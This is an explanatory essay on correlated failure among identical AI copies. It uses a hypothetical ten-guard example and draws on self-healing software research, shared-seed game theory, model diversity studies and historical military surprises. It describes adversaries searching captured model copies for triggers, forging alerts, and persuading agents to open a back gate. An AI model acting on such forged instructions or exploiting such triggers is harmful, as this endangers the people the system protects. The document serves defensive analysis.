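That warning is a small example of the strongest reply to the worry about monoculture. A repair that works for one copy should work for all of them, so a connected system of identical copies may recover faster than a varied one. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis applied this idea to ordinary software in *Software Self-Healing Using Collaborative Application Communities*. Checking every step of a running program would slow a computer badly, so in their design each computer checks only a small part. When one finds a fault, it sends the fault's location and a way to recover to all the others.

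When computers running the same program share the work of monitoring it for faults, each one slows down less as the group grows. "Software Self-Healing Using Collaborative Application Communities" estimates that 15 computers monitoring Apache, a widely used web server, would each slow down by about 73%. With 15,000 computers, the slowdown could fall to 6% each. A few computers might still fail before the group identified a new fault, but the rest would then be protected against it.

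Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009) built a system called ClearView, described in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*. It first recorded patterns in a program's memory that held whenever the program ran normally. When an attack caused a failure, ClearView looked for the patterns the attack had broken, tried patches that restored them, and kept the one that worked best.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, hired a hostile team to test ClearView on a group of computers that all ran the Firefox browser. ClearView blocked all ten of the team's attacks. For seven of them, it also found a patch that let the browser keep working, and it could patch two more after changes to its settings. Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software* reports that ClearView took about five minutes on average to find a successful patch. Perkins and colleagues put the average for human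 programmers at 28 days, including the time to distribute the fix. After an attack had hit a few computers, the patch protected every computer in the group, including those the attack had not reached.

A varied group would lose some of this benefit. If the computers had run five different browsers, each with its own flaw, the system would have needed five diagnoses, with fewer failures to learn from for each. If the ten guards had ten different designs and the attacker had a separate trick for each, repairing one guard's policy would not protect the other nine. Variety still makes an attack harder to prepare, but when guards can share a repair, a trick stops working sooner.

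### Slow repairs and harmful ones

ClearView's task was easier than repairing AI guards would be. It looked for two kinds of error that leave clear traces in a computer's memory, so it could detect an attack as it happened. A fooled guard opens the gate just as it would for a genuine delivery, and nobody may notice until something goes missing. The developer then has to work out which feature of the van caused the mistake. The repair may still be too narrow, as it was when KataGo's developers trained it against one kind of ring and adversaries found others.

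The advantage of working radios shrinks quickly when repairs are slow. In the example with a 20% chance of an alert, if the attacker can visit two more gates while the developer finds a repair, the expected loss rises from 4.5 guards to 6.2, and the chance of losing at least six rises from 33% to 51%. Even an immediate repair does not bring back what the attacker has already stolen or destroyed.

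A repair can also introduce a new flaw into every copy at once. Some of ClearView's candidate patches crashed the browser, so the system monitored patched computers and discarded such patches. A developer could similarly test a new policy on one guard before sending it to the rest. If that test gives the attacker time to visit a third gate, the expected loss rises to 7.0. The developer has to weigh this added loss against the chance that an untested repair will disable all the remaining guards.

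### False alerts

An attacker who cannot fool the guards with a van may still fool them with a warning. If the guards trust a forged alert that all deliveries are hostile, they will close ten gates to genuine visitors. A false all-clear could do more damage by making them open the gates.

Locasto and colleagues proposed that each member of a group independently confirm a reported fault before adopting a fix, or that the members vote if they have little reason to trust each other. Confirmation works well for many software faults, because a computer can run the suspicious input again and check whether the program fails. The hostile team that tested ClearView could not make it apply a patch without a real attack. But voting adds little when ten identical guards have read the same forged alert and have no other evidence. A useful check needs separate evidence, such as what each guard has seen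 at its own gate.

Copies may go on believing a false alert after its sender withdraws it. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated groups of 30 agents and added members who held a claim whatever the others thought. Once the whole group had accepted the claim, the researchers gradually allowed those members to change their minds, but the group went on believing it. The claims were about matters such as the next day's temperature, and the models were small. Stronger models might be easier to correct.

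Copies made more sceptical may ignore a real warning from the only copy that has seen the danger. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of both excessive trust and excessive scepticism. In one, an agent used reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, to choose between options such as routes. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

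In the other test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew some facts that the others didn't. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other.

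The ten guards face the same choice when they decide how many alerts to require before they act. Suppose that each guard has a 1% chance of raising a false alert on an ordinary night, independently of the others:

| Alerts needed before all guards act | Expected loss in a real attack | Six or more lost in a real attack | Ordinary nights with a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 33% | 10% |
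| Two | 7.6 | 74% | 0.4% |

Waiting for a second alert nearly eliminates false shutdowns but more than doubles the chance that the attacker wins. It also protects only against mistakes that the guards make separately. If their shared policy misclassifies something harmless as an attack, an attacker can show that thing to two guards on the same night and close all ten gates.

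## What randomness and diversity can protect, and what they cost

Warnings and repairs only help after a trick has fooled at least one guard. A developer can also act earlier, by making the copies' choices harder to predict or by making the copies less alike. The developer can give every copy the same secret random number in advance, called a shared seed, so that they all make the same unpredictable choice. With private randomness, each copy instead makes its own random choices, which even the other copies can't predict. The developer can also give some copies a different design.

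### Two copies and two sites

Suppose two copies have to meet at a northern or a southern site, and an adversary who knows their policy blocks one of the sites. The copies can't communicate, and they succeed only if both go to the open site.

If the policy always sends them north, the adversary blocks the northern site and they never succeed.

With private randomness, one copy goes north with probability x and the other with probability y. They succeed with probability xy if the adversary blocks the south and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the adversary blocks the north, so the adversary blocks whichever direction makes success less likely. The product of these two probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The copies reach 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin.

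With a shared seed, both copies use the same secret coin toss, so they always arrive at the same site. They succeed with probability 1/2 because the adversary blocks that site half the time.

The shared seed raises the copies' chance of success by sending them both to the same site. With separate coin tosses, they would go to different sites half the time. Each copy's chance of finding the open site is 1/2 either way.

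The toss should sometimes be biased. If a meeting in the north is worth twice as much as one in the south, the copies should go north only a third of the time. If they went north more often, the adversary would gain by always blocking the north.

Extra sites help copies that share a seed but not copies that rely on private randomness. If there are ten sites and the adversary blocks one, copies that share a seed succeed 90% of the time. Copies that rely on private randomness still succeed at most 25% of the time, because spreading over more sites makes them less likely to meet. To derive the 25% limit, let pᵢ be the chance that both copies choose site i. The square roots of these chances add up to at most 1. If the adversary blocks the most likely meeting place, which has chance p₁, the copies meet elsewhere with chance at most √p₁ × (1 − √p₁), which never exceeds 1/4.

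How much a seed helps also depends on how many copies have to arrive. Suppose ten copies choose between two sites, and the adversary blocks one:

| Copies needed at the open site | Known plan: five go to each site | Each copy tosses its own coin | Shared seed sends all ten to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 38% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
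| 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |

If half of the copies are enough, the best plan needs no secret. The copies can split up by serial number, and it does not matter if the adversary knows how they split. A secret seed is worth having when more than half of the copies must be in the same place.

### The cost of lacking a shared seed

In 1997 Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced a general solution for games like this, the team-maxmin equilibrium. The members of a team all receive the same payoff. They can agree on probabilities beforehand but must draw their actions separately, and they choose the probabilities that do best against the adversary's best reply:

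team-maxmin value = max over s₁, …, s_N of [min over b of the expected payoff]

Here sᵢ is the set of probabilities that copy i uses, N is the number of copies and b is the adversary's action. If success is worth 1, the value of the two-site game is 1/4.

The copies need to choose these probabilities together. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) show in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that players who each adjust only their own behaviour can get stuck at a value of 0. If both copies always go north and the adversary blocks the north, neither copy gains by switching, because it would arrive in the south alone.

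Basilico and colleagues also measured how much a team loses when its members can't correlate their choices. They divided the team's value with a shared random choice by its value without one, and called the ratio the price of uncorrelation. If each of N copies has m possible actions, they proved that the maximum ratio is m^(N−1). The worst case is a game in which the adversary leaves only one of m sites open and every copy has to be there. For ten copies and two sites, a shared seed gives a 50% chance of success and private randomness gives about 0.1%, a ratio of 512.

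Their proof also provides a fallback for copies that lose their seed. One copy chooses each action with the same overall probability as in the best plan that uses a seed, and every other copy chooses evenly among the actions that plan might have given it. Each combination of actions in the original plan then occurs at least 1/m^(N−1) times as often as it did with the seed.

The average loss was much smaller. When Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio for two teammates settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even for four teammates. In these games, teammates usually still earn something when their actions are mismatched, whereas copies that have to meet earn nothing when they miss each other.

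The loss also stays modest if the adversary can only slow the team down. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, studied teams travelling across a road network while opponents raise the cost of some roads. In their simplest example, the team pays once for each road it uses, however many members take it. Members with a shared random choice all take the same road, while members who choose separately spread out and pay for more roads. If there are m equally long roads and N members, the cost rises by a factor of

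m × [1 − (1 − 1/m)ᴺ]

With ten roads and ten members, this is about 6.5. If the adversary could instead close all but one road and everyone had to take the open one, the price of uncorrelation would be a billion.

A shared seed is still a poor substitute for communication during play, because it can't carry information that arrives after the copies have received the seed. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) distinguishes between a correlation device, which gives the team its instructions before play starts, and a communication device, which also carries messages during play. Suppose a lookout can see which of two sites the adversary has blocked. With a radio, the lookout can send both copies to the open site every time. With only a seed, they succeed half the time, and with neither, a quarter of the time. In the paper's randomly generated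 three-player games, however, the average advantage of communication over a correlation device was small, with a ratio below 2 even where the worst case exceeded 45.

Agents also have to agree on what a seed means. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a version of the two-site game in which one site was worth twice as much as the other. Existing training methods, including one that used a shared signal, fell well short of the best possible result. The researchers got close to it by first letting the agents practise while they could see each other's moves, then training them to reproduce that joint play from a common signal. In a patrol game with four sites, where both defenders had to reach the site under attack, the defenders learned to agree on which site each signal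 stood for.

Identical deterministic copies need no such training to agree, because copies with the same role, observations and seed take the same action. Cacciamani and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best seeded plan efficiently if teammates observe the same things, but that the problem is computationally hard in general, when their observations may differ.

### What a shared seed leaves exposed

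A shared seed hides which action the copies will take, but it leaves their failure region unchanged. If the ten guards use a seed to decide which gates to watch most closely, an attacker can't predict where they will be, but the painted van will still fool any guard it meets. The seed z is another input, so copy i takes the action π(oᵢ, z). If the van produces the wrong action for every value of z, keeping z secret does not prevent the failure.

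A seed can protect against triggers that work only for some of its values. Suppose the guards know five ways to check a van, and each night the seed picks the one they all use. If the painted van passes two of the five checks, it has a 40% chance of fooling every guard it meets that night and a 60% chance of fooling none. As with guards that all have the same view, using the same check is worse than choosing separately when the trick is weak, as it is here, but better when the trick is strong, as it would be if the van passed four of the five checks.

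An adversary who reads the seed from one copy can predict all of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adversary has captured and read any given copy. For ten copies, the chance that the seed has leaked is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If all ten copies have to meet at one of two sites, their chance of success falls from 50% to 30%. Adding copies makes a leak more likely. A copy with private randomness can draw a new number when it has to choose, so capturing it earlier reveals nothing about that choice.

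A shared seed can be better than private randomness even if it might leak. In the game with two copies, sharing a seed that leaks with probability r lets the copies succeed with probability (1 − r)/2. This is higher than the 1/4 they get with private randomness as long as r is below one half. They would do better still if they knew when the seed had leaked, because they could then switch to private randomness.

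The adversary may not need to capture a copy. If the copies set out one after another, anyone who sees the first go north knows where the rest are going. The developer can limit the damage by replacing the seed often or giving different seeds to different groups. If the ten guards formed five pairs with a seed each, one captured guard would expose only its own pair, but the pairs could no longer use their seeds to coordinate with one another. If the developer replaces seeds often, a copy that misses an update will use an old seed. In the two-site game, two copies with unrelated seeds do no better than two copies tossing separate coins.

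Private randomness has little effect on a flaw that every copy has. If the van fools a guard whatever random number the guard draws, giving each guard a separate number doesn't help. Private randomness does make the copies less predictable, both to the adversary and to each other, just as raising the temperature made language models better at differing and worse at matching.

### Randomising the memory layout

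Ordinary software has a defence that makes copies differ with almost no effect on how well they coordinate. Many attacks depend on knowing where a particular piece of code is in memory. Operating systems therefore load the parts of a program at random addresses, so the layout differs from machine to machine. Every copy still has the same flaw, but an attack written for one layout will usually crash a machine with another layout instead of taking control of it.

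If there are 1,000 equally likely layouts, one version of the attack will take over about one machine in 1,000. This protects ten machines well, but an attacker who can reach 100,000 will still take over about 100 and may crash many of the others. If another flaw reveals one machine's layout, the attacker learns nothing about machines that drew their layouts separately, but could learn the layouts of machines that share its seed.

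Randomising the memory layout changes addresses that an attacker relies on but other programs don't. The program still gives the same answers, so it works with other programs as well as before. But randomisation doesn't protect against a fault that doesn't depend on particular addresses. Windows already randomised its memory layout when the CrowdStrike file crashed millions of Windows machines.

A developer could rearrange a neural network in a similar way, by reordering the units in each layer along with their connections. The network would still give the same answers, so it would still open the gate to the painted van. Rearranging can protect against an attack on memory, which depends on how the computer stores the program, but not against a trigger, which depends only on the policy. To protect a copy against triggers, the developer has to change what it does on at least some inputs, which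 can make that copy harder for the others to predict.

### Different designs at the ten gates

Suppose the ten guards stand in a line and the developer gives them several designs, grouping guards with the same design together. Assume for now that a trick fools every guard of one design and no others. A gap opens if two neighbouring guards choose different fences. Neighbours choose the same fence 99% of the time if they share a design and 90% of the time if they don't, independently for each pair. The attacker wins by fooling six guards.

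| Designs | Most guards one trick can fool | Tricks needed to fool six | Chance that no gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 62% |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 39% |

With a second design, the attacker needs two tricks instead of one, but only if the developer divides the guards evenly. If six guards share one design and four share the other, one trick is enough. A third design makes gaps more likely, and the attacker still needs only two tricks.

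The arrangement of the designs also affects coordination. If two designs are kept in separate blocks, only one pair of neighbours has different designs. If the designs alternated along the line, all nine pairs would be mixed and the chance of avoiding a gap would drop from 83% to 39%, with no added protection in this example.

The developer could recover some of the lost coordination by giving every design the same written rule for choosing a fence. The guards would then only need to agree on how to apply the rule, and they could still judge vans differently. Chirra and colleagues' kitchen programs worked almost as well with independently written partners as with copies of themselves, but they all came from one model. Different models might apply the same rule less consistently.

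A trick that works against one design can also work against another. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tended to fail on the same inputs, so adding a second design protects only against flaws the two don't share.

Suppose 20% of the triggers for one guard design also work on the other. An attacker who keeps finding new triggers for the first design will need five on average to get one that fools both. This delay is useful if each search takes a lot of effort, but it may add little if the attacker can search easily on captured copies.

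### Training several models on the same data

A cheaper way to get different models is to train the same kind of model several times with different random seeds. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine when this makes the models less likely to all fail on the same input. They imagine a table for one input, with a row for every possible random seed and a column for every set of training data the developer might have collected. Each cell records whether the resulting model gets the input right.

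The developer has only one set of data, and therefore one column. If most of the cells in that column are right, training again with a new seed will probably fix an error, but if nearly all of them are wrong, more seeds won't help because the data lack the information the models need.

Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of people that is missing from the training data. If the group makes up a fraction g of the population, the chance that n random examples include nobody from it is

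(1 − g)ⁿ

If a group makes up one person in 1,000, the chance that randomly drawn training data include none of its members is 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. If the group is missing, every model may wrongly reject its members, however many models the developer trains. Similarly, if the guards' training data contain no hijacked delivery vans, ten training runs may produce ten models that all accept a hijacked van because of its colours.

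When the errors come mainly from the training seed, retraining works much better. The paper's guarantee applies to training methods that usually give the same answer on new data if the seed stays fixed. Let q be the chance that a single model gets the input wrong, and ρ the chance that two models trained with the same seed on different data disagree about it. For q below one half, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of data, k models all fail with probability at most

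(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bound for three models is 0.2³ = 0.8%. There is still up to a 10% chance that the data are unsuitable and the bound does not hold.

Methods with this property need a lot of data. If the developer doesn't need the property for another reason, training each model on a separate part of the data is usually more efficient. The models' errors on a given input are then independent, but each model has fewer examples to learn from and may be less accurate.

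These guarantees cover an input fixed before training. An attacker who has captured a copy of each model can search for an input that fools them all, and the formula does not limit the chance of finding one. The trained models would also have different weights, so they would be less able to predict one another.

### Robots that needed different roles

Different policies can also help when nobody is attacking, because they make it easier for teammates to take different roles. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, trained two identical robots to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The corridor was wide enough for only one robot except at two recesses in the middle, so one had to give way. In one version both robots ran the same policy, and in the other each had its own.

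In simulation, separate policies learned the task in about 20 rounds of training and the shared policy in about 300. Each version then ran ten times on real robots. The robots with separate policies did as well as in simulation, but those with a shared policy finished within a minute in only five of the ten runs. In the slower runs, the robots kept changing which of them would give way.

Because the robots started in mirror-image positions, the shared policy had to tell them apart by their speeds. Real speed measurements are noisy, and small errors made the robots switch roles. With separate policies, the weights already determined which robot would give way.

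A later experiment, in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024), tested how teams adapt when conditions change. In a simulation, a large robot and a small one, joined together, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first either robot could fit through either gap. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers narrowed one gap so that the large robot no longer fitted.

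| Training round | Change | Separate policies | Identical policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both gaps wide | Learn the task | Learn the task |
| 100 | One gap narrows | Fall to about 50% success | Fall to about 50% success |
| 100–700 | Gap stays narrow | Learn to send the large robot through the wide gap | Do not learn this |
| 700 | Gap widens | Recover fully | Recover fully |
| 900 | Gap narrows again | Not affected | Fall again |

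The separate policies were nearly the same when the gap narrowed, so they did not protect the team from that first change. They helped later by becoming different as training continued, and the team kept what it had learned when the gap widened again. Copies whose weights stay fixed after release could not adapt this way until the developer retrained them.

The identical policies may have failed mainly because they had no information about which robot they were controlling. In a similar task in the 2023 paper, the robots' observations did not indicate their size, so a shared policy had no basis for sending the large robot to the wide gap. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether identical copies have the same blind spots.

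Labels would probably have helped. In another test from 2024, four agents had to explore different corridors. Numbering them let a shared policy produce several kinds of behaviour, but they still learned more slowly and did worse than agents with enough built-in variety. More recent language models seem to use labels better. In Yuan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, copies given labels and a good instruction divided their targets almost perfectly.

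Diversity can also make learning harder. A shared policy is trained on every robot's experience, so giving each robot its own policy leaves less data for each one. When Bettini and colleagues trained simulated football teams, players with identical policies often all chased the ball. But in five-a-side games with kicking, when there was no limit on how much policies could differ, the players became so different that they failed to learn the game.

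The best teams combined a shared policy with an individual adjustment for each player, and the researchers set how different the players could be. In one such team, a player learned to act as goalkeeper, although nobody had assigned that role and all the players had the same body. A team of this kind won 50.6% of 10,000 matches against a team whose players all had the same policy. A developer could build the ten guards the same way, with a shared policy and small individual adjustments. But a flaw in the shared policy would still affect all ten unless the adjustments happened to correct it.

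### Different models that follow each other

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents running different AI models can still fail together if they follow each other more in a crisis. Adding more agents, or more kinds of agent, does not smooth out the resulting jump in harm. Interaction alone does not create this risk. If agents always follow their peers to the same degree, average harm is higher but stays close to one predictable level in a large fleet.

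Nobody has tested whether AI agents follow each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture. They cite an earlier experiment in which Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a study of how financial professionals follow the crowd. The models acted on their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. How much agents follow each other therefore depends partly on their operators' instructions.

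Different designs may also offer less protection against persuasion than against technical attacks. A software exploit written for one program often fails on another. But a false but plausible request relies on the agent's task rather than its design, so it may work on any agent that does the same job. For example, a forged message that a fire has blocked the main road could lead guards of any design to open a back gate.

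In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the rates of spread through the two routes are added together. Suppose each compromised agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical flaws and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach about 31% of the fleet. If different designs halve the technical spread, the total falls to 0.8 and outbreaks die out. If persuasion alone reaches 1.1, no amount of variety in the software will bring the total below 1.

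Agents can resist persuasion better if they can check who wrote an instruction, and if a request from another agent never carries the authority of the person in charge. The developer can also limit which agents may contact each other, or divide them into groups that work in separate environments. In the model, dividing the agents reduces the risk only if the groups face crises at different times, so it would do little against a crisis that affects a whole market.

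## Whether human forces fail together in the same way

Armies face much the same choice as the guards' developer. They make their members alike so that each unit can predict the others, but this may also give them the same blind spots. The copies' shared flaws therefore count against them less if people in human forces are also very alike.

### How armies make people alike

The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* calls doctrine, the Corps' official teaching about how to fight, the basis for "harmonious actions and mutual understanding". All Marines go through similar basic training. In drills, such as preparing an aircraft for flight, they repeat a task without variation until they can do it quickly and together. The Corps also wants its leaders to communicate implicitly, using a few familiar phrases or anticipating each other's thoughts, because this is faster than giving detailed instructions.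 The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, says that soldiers who share a doctrine can work together even in hastily assembled units.

This is the human version of coordination through shared design, but training makes people much less alike than shared weights make copies. The Marine Corps Association's *Implicit Communications* says that only an "unacceptably small percentage" of leaders and subordinates communicate implicitly. The Marine Corps warns against treating Marines of the same rank and speciality as interchangeable. It also sees a use for variety in equipment, because specialised equipment tends to be more vulnerable to countermeasures.

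Drill standardises what people do more than how they judge. Two gun crews may load the same way while their commanders disagree about whether an approaching truck is hostile. The painted van trick exploits a flaw in judgement, so an army can gain much of the benefit of sameness without making all its officers vulnerable to it. But an organisation can lose that protection if it acts on only one judgement.

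### Israel's mistake in 1973

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. Most of Israel's army were reservists, who needed two or three days' notice to mobilise. Military intelligence did not warn of war until about 4:30 that morning, and expected it to start at 6 p.m. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died before the war ended.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed the surprise largely on an assumption known as "the conception", which had two parts:

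1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable its main airfields.
2. Syria would attack only if Egypt attacked at the same time.

Egypt did not yet have that air power, so the assumption implied that neither country would attack. It had rested on good information, but in 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a limited war that did not require long-range air strikes. This made the first part of the assumption false, and the second part then no longer ruled out an attack by the other country.

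Israeli military intelligence received many warnings in the last days before the war but explained them away. It thought the Syrian build-up was defensive and the Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal were holding an exercise, as they had before. In *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, Bob reports testimony that a similar build-up in May 1973 had made this mistake more likely. Some senior officers had feared an attack then, but intelligence correctly judged it an exercise, which made the analysts more confident in October. The exercise worked as a trigger because Egypt could stage it deliberately and Israeli intelligence would misread it.

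Several officers did not accept the official view:

- Avraham Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, warned the commander of the navy on 30 September.
- Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, gave a superior documents about Egypt's war preparations on 1 and 3 October, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.
- Aviezer Ya'ari, who headed the Syrian branch of military intelligence, told Northern Command that war was likely in October.
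- Yosef Zeira, who headed a unit that ran double agents, doubted that the Egyptian movements were an exercise. Zeira had to leave one meeting for refusing to withdraw a dissenting opinion.

Ya'ari's case shows how the organisation suppressed such doubts. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that Ya'ari had gone outside the chain of command to warn Northern Command. The head of research, Arye Shalev, reprimanded Ya'ari and said to pass on the assessment that nothing was happening. Ya'ari's daily report on 3 October left the warning out.

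The dissenters also had no other way to reach the country's leaders. The Agranat Commission found that only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence, and that the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet received only its estimate. That body's director, Eli Zeira, had assured the army that it would get enough warning to mobilise. The army relied on this assurance so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without reservists.

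On 5 October the official estimate still gave war a low probability. By one count, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria already thought war was certain or highly likely, but Yona Bendman, the head of the Egyptian desk, testified that most analysts still expected no war. If the first account is right, a simple vote would have reversed the estimate. The estimate changed only after a telegram with the two armies' plans arrived overnight. According to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, the telegram moved the estimate to near certainty.

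The country's leaders relied on one answer, so people with different judgements failed together. The cabinet in effect had one assessor, however many analysts worked on the question. Identical copies also amount to one assessor, even when nobody suppresses dissent.

Other forces have failed as Israel's did. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, notes that people also received reliable warnings but misinterpreted them before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and before China attacked in Korea. Historians study these cases because the defenders were surprised, so we cannot use them to estimate how often human forces fail this way.

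### The extra brigade on the Golan

The doubts of one general, Yitzhak Hofi, did make a difference in 1973. He led Northern Command, which had 77 tanks on the Golan Heights facing about 800 Syrian ones. From high ground, he could see that the Syrian force was growing and that its anti-aircraft missiles were unusually far forward. *Major General Yitzhak Hofi* (Rabinovich, 2014) describes how, 12 days before the war, he interrupted a meeting about buying aircraft to say that the Syrians could strike without warning and that Northern Command might not be able to stop them.

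The other generals went on discussing aircraft, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, insisted that they respond. The army then sent a second armoured brigade, whose last units arrived hours before the attack. That night the Syrians almost destroyed the original brigade. The second held the northern end of the line long enough for reservists to arrive, and Rabinovich credits Hofi with in effect saving the Golan.

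Hofi only had to convince Dayan that the army should prepare for war in case military intelligence was wrong. The commission's final report, as described in JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, found that the attack surprised Northern Command less than Southern Command. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) adds that the chief of staff put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front on 5 October. A dissenting commander can therefore limit a failure without changing the official belief, if they have forces to move or can persuade someone who does.

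### Mission command

Armies also try to make room for such judgement in advance through mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The practice grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena. A commander sets a goal and a time limit and provides resources, and subordinates can change the plan if it no longer serves the goal. In 1864, for example, the American general Ulysses S. Grant told William Sherman to break up an opposing army and advance as far as possible into enemy territory, but left the campaign plan to Sherman.

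The US Army gives two reasons for letting officers on the spot decide how to carry out their orders. These officers often know more than headquarters, and no commander can make every decision in time. The Army says agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on the method, but some operations still need tight control, such as several units breaking through an obstacle together.

The landing at Omaha Beach in Normandy on 6 June 1944 shows how differences in judgement can help. The plan called for 64 tanks fitted with flotation screens to swim ashore ahead of the infantry, but the sea was rough that morning. According to American Heritage's *First Wave*, young Army captains on the spot decided whether to launch the tanks. Balkoski quotes an earlier recommendation that an Army officer who understood the tanks' limits should decide if the sea was rough.

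In the eastern sector, most crews launched their tanks. In the western sector, Dean Rockwell, a Navy lieutenant in charge of the landing craft, judged the sea too rough and had the tanks carried to the beach. Henry Sullivan, an ensign commanding a craft in the eastern sector, launched one tank, saw it sink and carried the other three ashore. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 031* (2019) gives these results:

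| What happened to the tanks | Tanks | Reached the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell's craft carried them | 32 | 28 |
| Crews launched them at sea | 29 | 2 |
| Sullivan's craft carried them after its first tank sank | 3 | 3 |

*D Day*, from the US Army's official history of the landing, also reports that only five of the 32 eastern tanks got ashore, but it says three stayed aboard because of a damaged ramp and gives heavier losses for the western tanks.

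By the Navy's figures, 33 tanks reached the beach. If all 64 had launched and survived at the same rate as those that did launch, about four would have arrived. If Rockwell's choice had applied to all 64, about 56 would have. These are rough estimates, because the two sectors faced different defences, but they show how making different choices can prevent the worst result and also rule out the best one. Identical copies with the same view of the sea would probably have made one choice for all 64 tanks.

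Mission command lets subordinates act on local information and brings more than one judgment to a decision. Identical copies would get only the first advantage in full. A copy that sees a calm sea can launch while another that sees high waves does not, but copies that see the same waves will not provide a second opinion about whether the waves are too high.

Initiative also helped different kinds of human units coordinate at Omaha. Several destroyers moved close to the beach to fire at German positions, some before their commanders ordered it. Most of the troops had lost their radios in the surf. *Operation Neptune* (Bereiter, 2019) describes how the captain of the destroyer *Carmick* noticed where the tanks on the beach were shooting and fired at the same place. When the tank crews switched to another target, the ship did too. The captain concluded that the crews were hoping ships would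 do this. The ship and the tank crews didn't need to know each other's policies, because they could see what the other was doing and shared an aim.

Armies do not always follow mission command in practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Marine Corps expects officers to disagree openly before a commander decides, and then to support the decision as if it were their own. That support makes a force easier to coordinate but can preserve a mistake. On 8 October 1973, the Israeli general Ariel Sharon at first refused an order to attack, then carried it out with bad results. According to JTA, a commission cleared Sharon of breaching discipline and found that his initial judgement had been right.

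### Copies and people on four points

Copies are more alike in their judgements than people are. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one model agreed far more often than people did, but the questions were about things like cities and colours, not military decisions. Soldiers with the same training probably agree more than strangers do. The dissenters of 1973 and the officers at Omaha show that trained people can still disagree when it matters, but not how often they do.

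An enemy can also test tricks more easily on AI copies than on people. It can read a human army's manuals and watch how the army reacts to exercises, but it can't practise on a copy of the army's intelligence chief. Suppose each disguise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 1,000 disguises on a captured AI copy has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, while an attacker who can try only three, in the open, has a 0.3% chance. The attack on KataGo is strong evidence that practising on a fixed copy can work.

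People may still be easier to deceive per attempt, because human deceivers understand how people think. Egypt, for example, knew without thousands of trials that a familiar exercise might seem harmless. Nobody has compared how often deception succeeds against people and AI systems on the same military task, so the claim that human forces are harder to trick overall is conjecture.

Copies should learn faster as a group than people do, since one repair can fix them all if it can reach them. Lessons often spread slowly among people. Rockwell's order did not reach the craft in the eastern sector, where crews kept launching tanks that sank. The Agranat Commission published its first findings six months after the surprise attack, and the US Army's 2019 manual drew on seven years of experience with mission command. But people can also apply a lesson too broadly, just as a repair can make AI guards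 too suspicious. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to seek peace, Israeli military intelligence still thought the visit might be a deception.

People are more likely to dissent, but what that is worth depends on who listens. Suppose ten officers receive the same evidence and each independently has a 20% chance of seeing through a deception and warning the commander. If each warning has probability h of changing the decision, the officers prevent the surprise with probability

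1 − (1 − 0.2h)¹⁰

Ten identical deterministic copies with the same evidence either all see through the deception or all miss it. If they also have a 20% chance, and the commander follows their unanimous advice, the comparison is:

| Chance that one officer's warning changes the decision | Ten officers prevent the surprise | Ten copies prevent the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 20% |
| 50% | 65% | 20% |
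| 10% | 18% | 20% |

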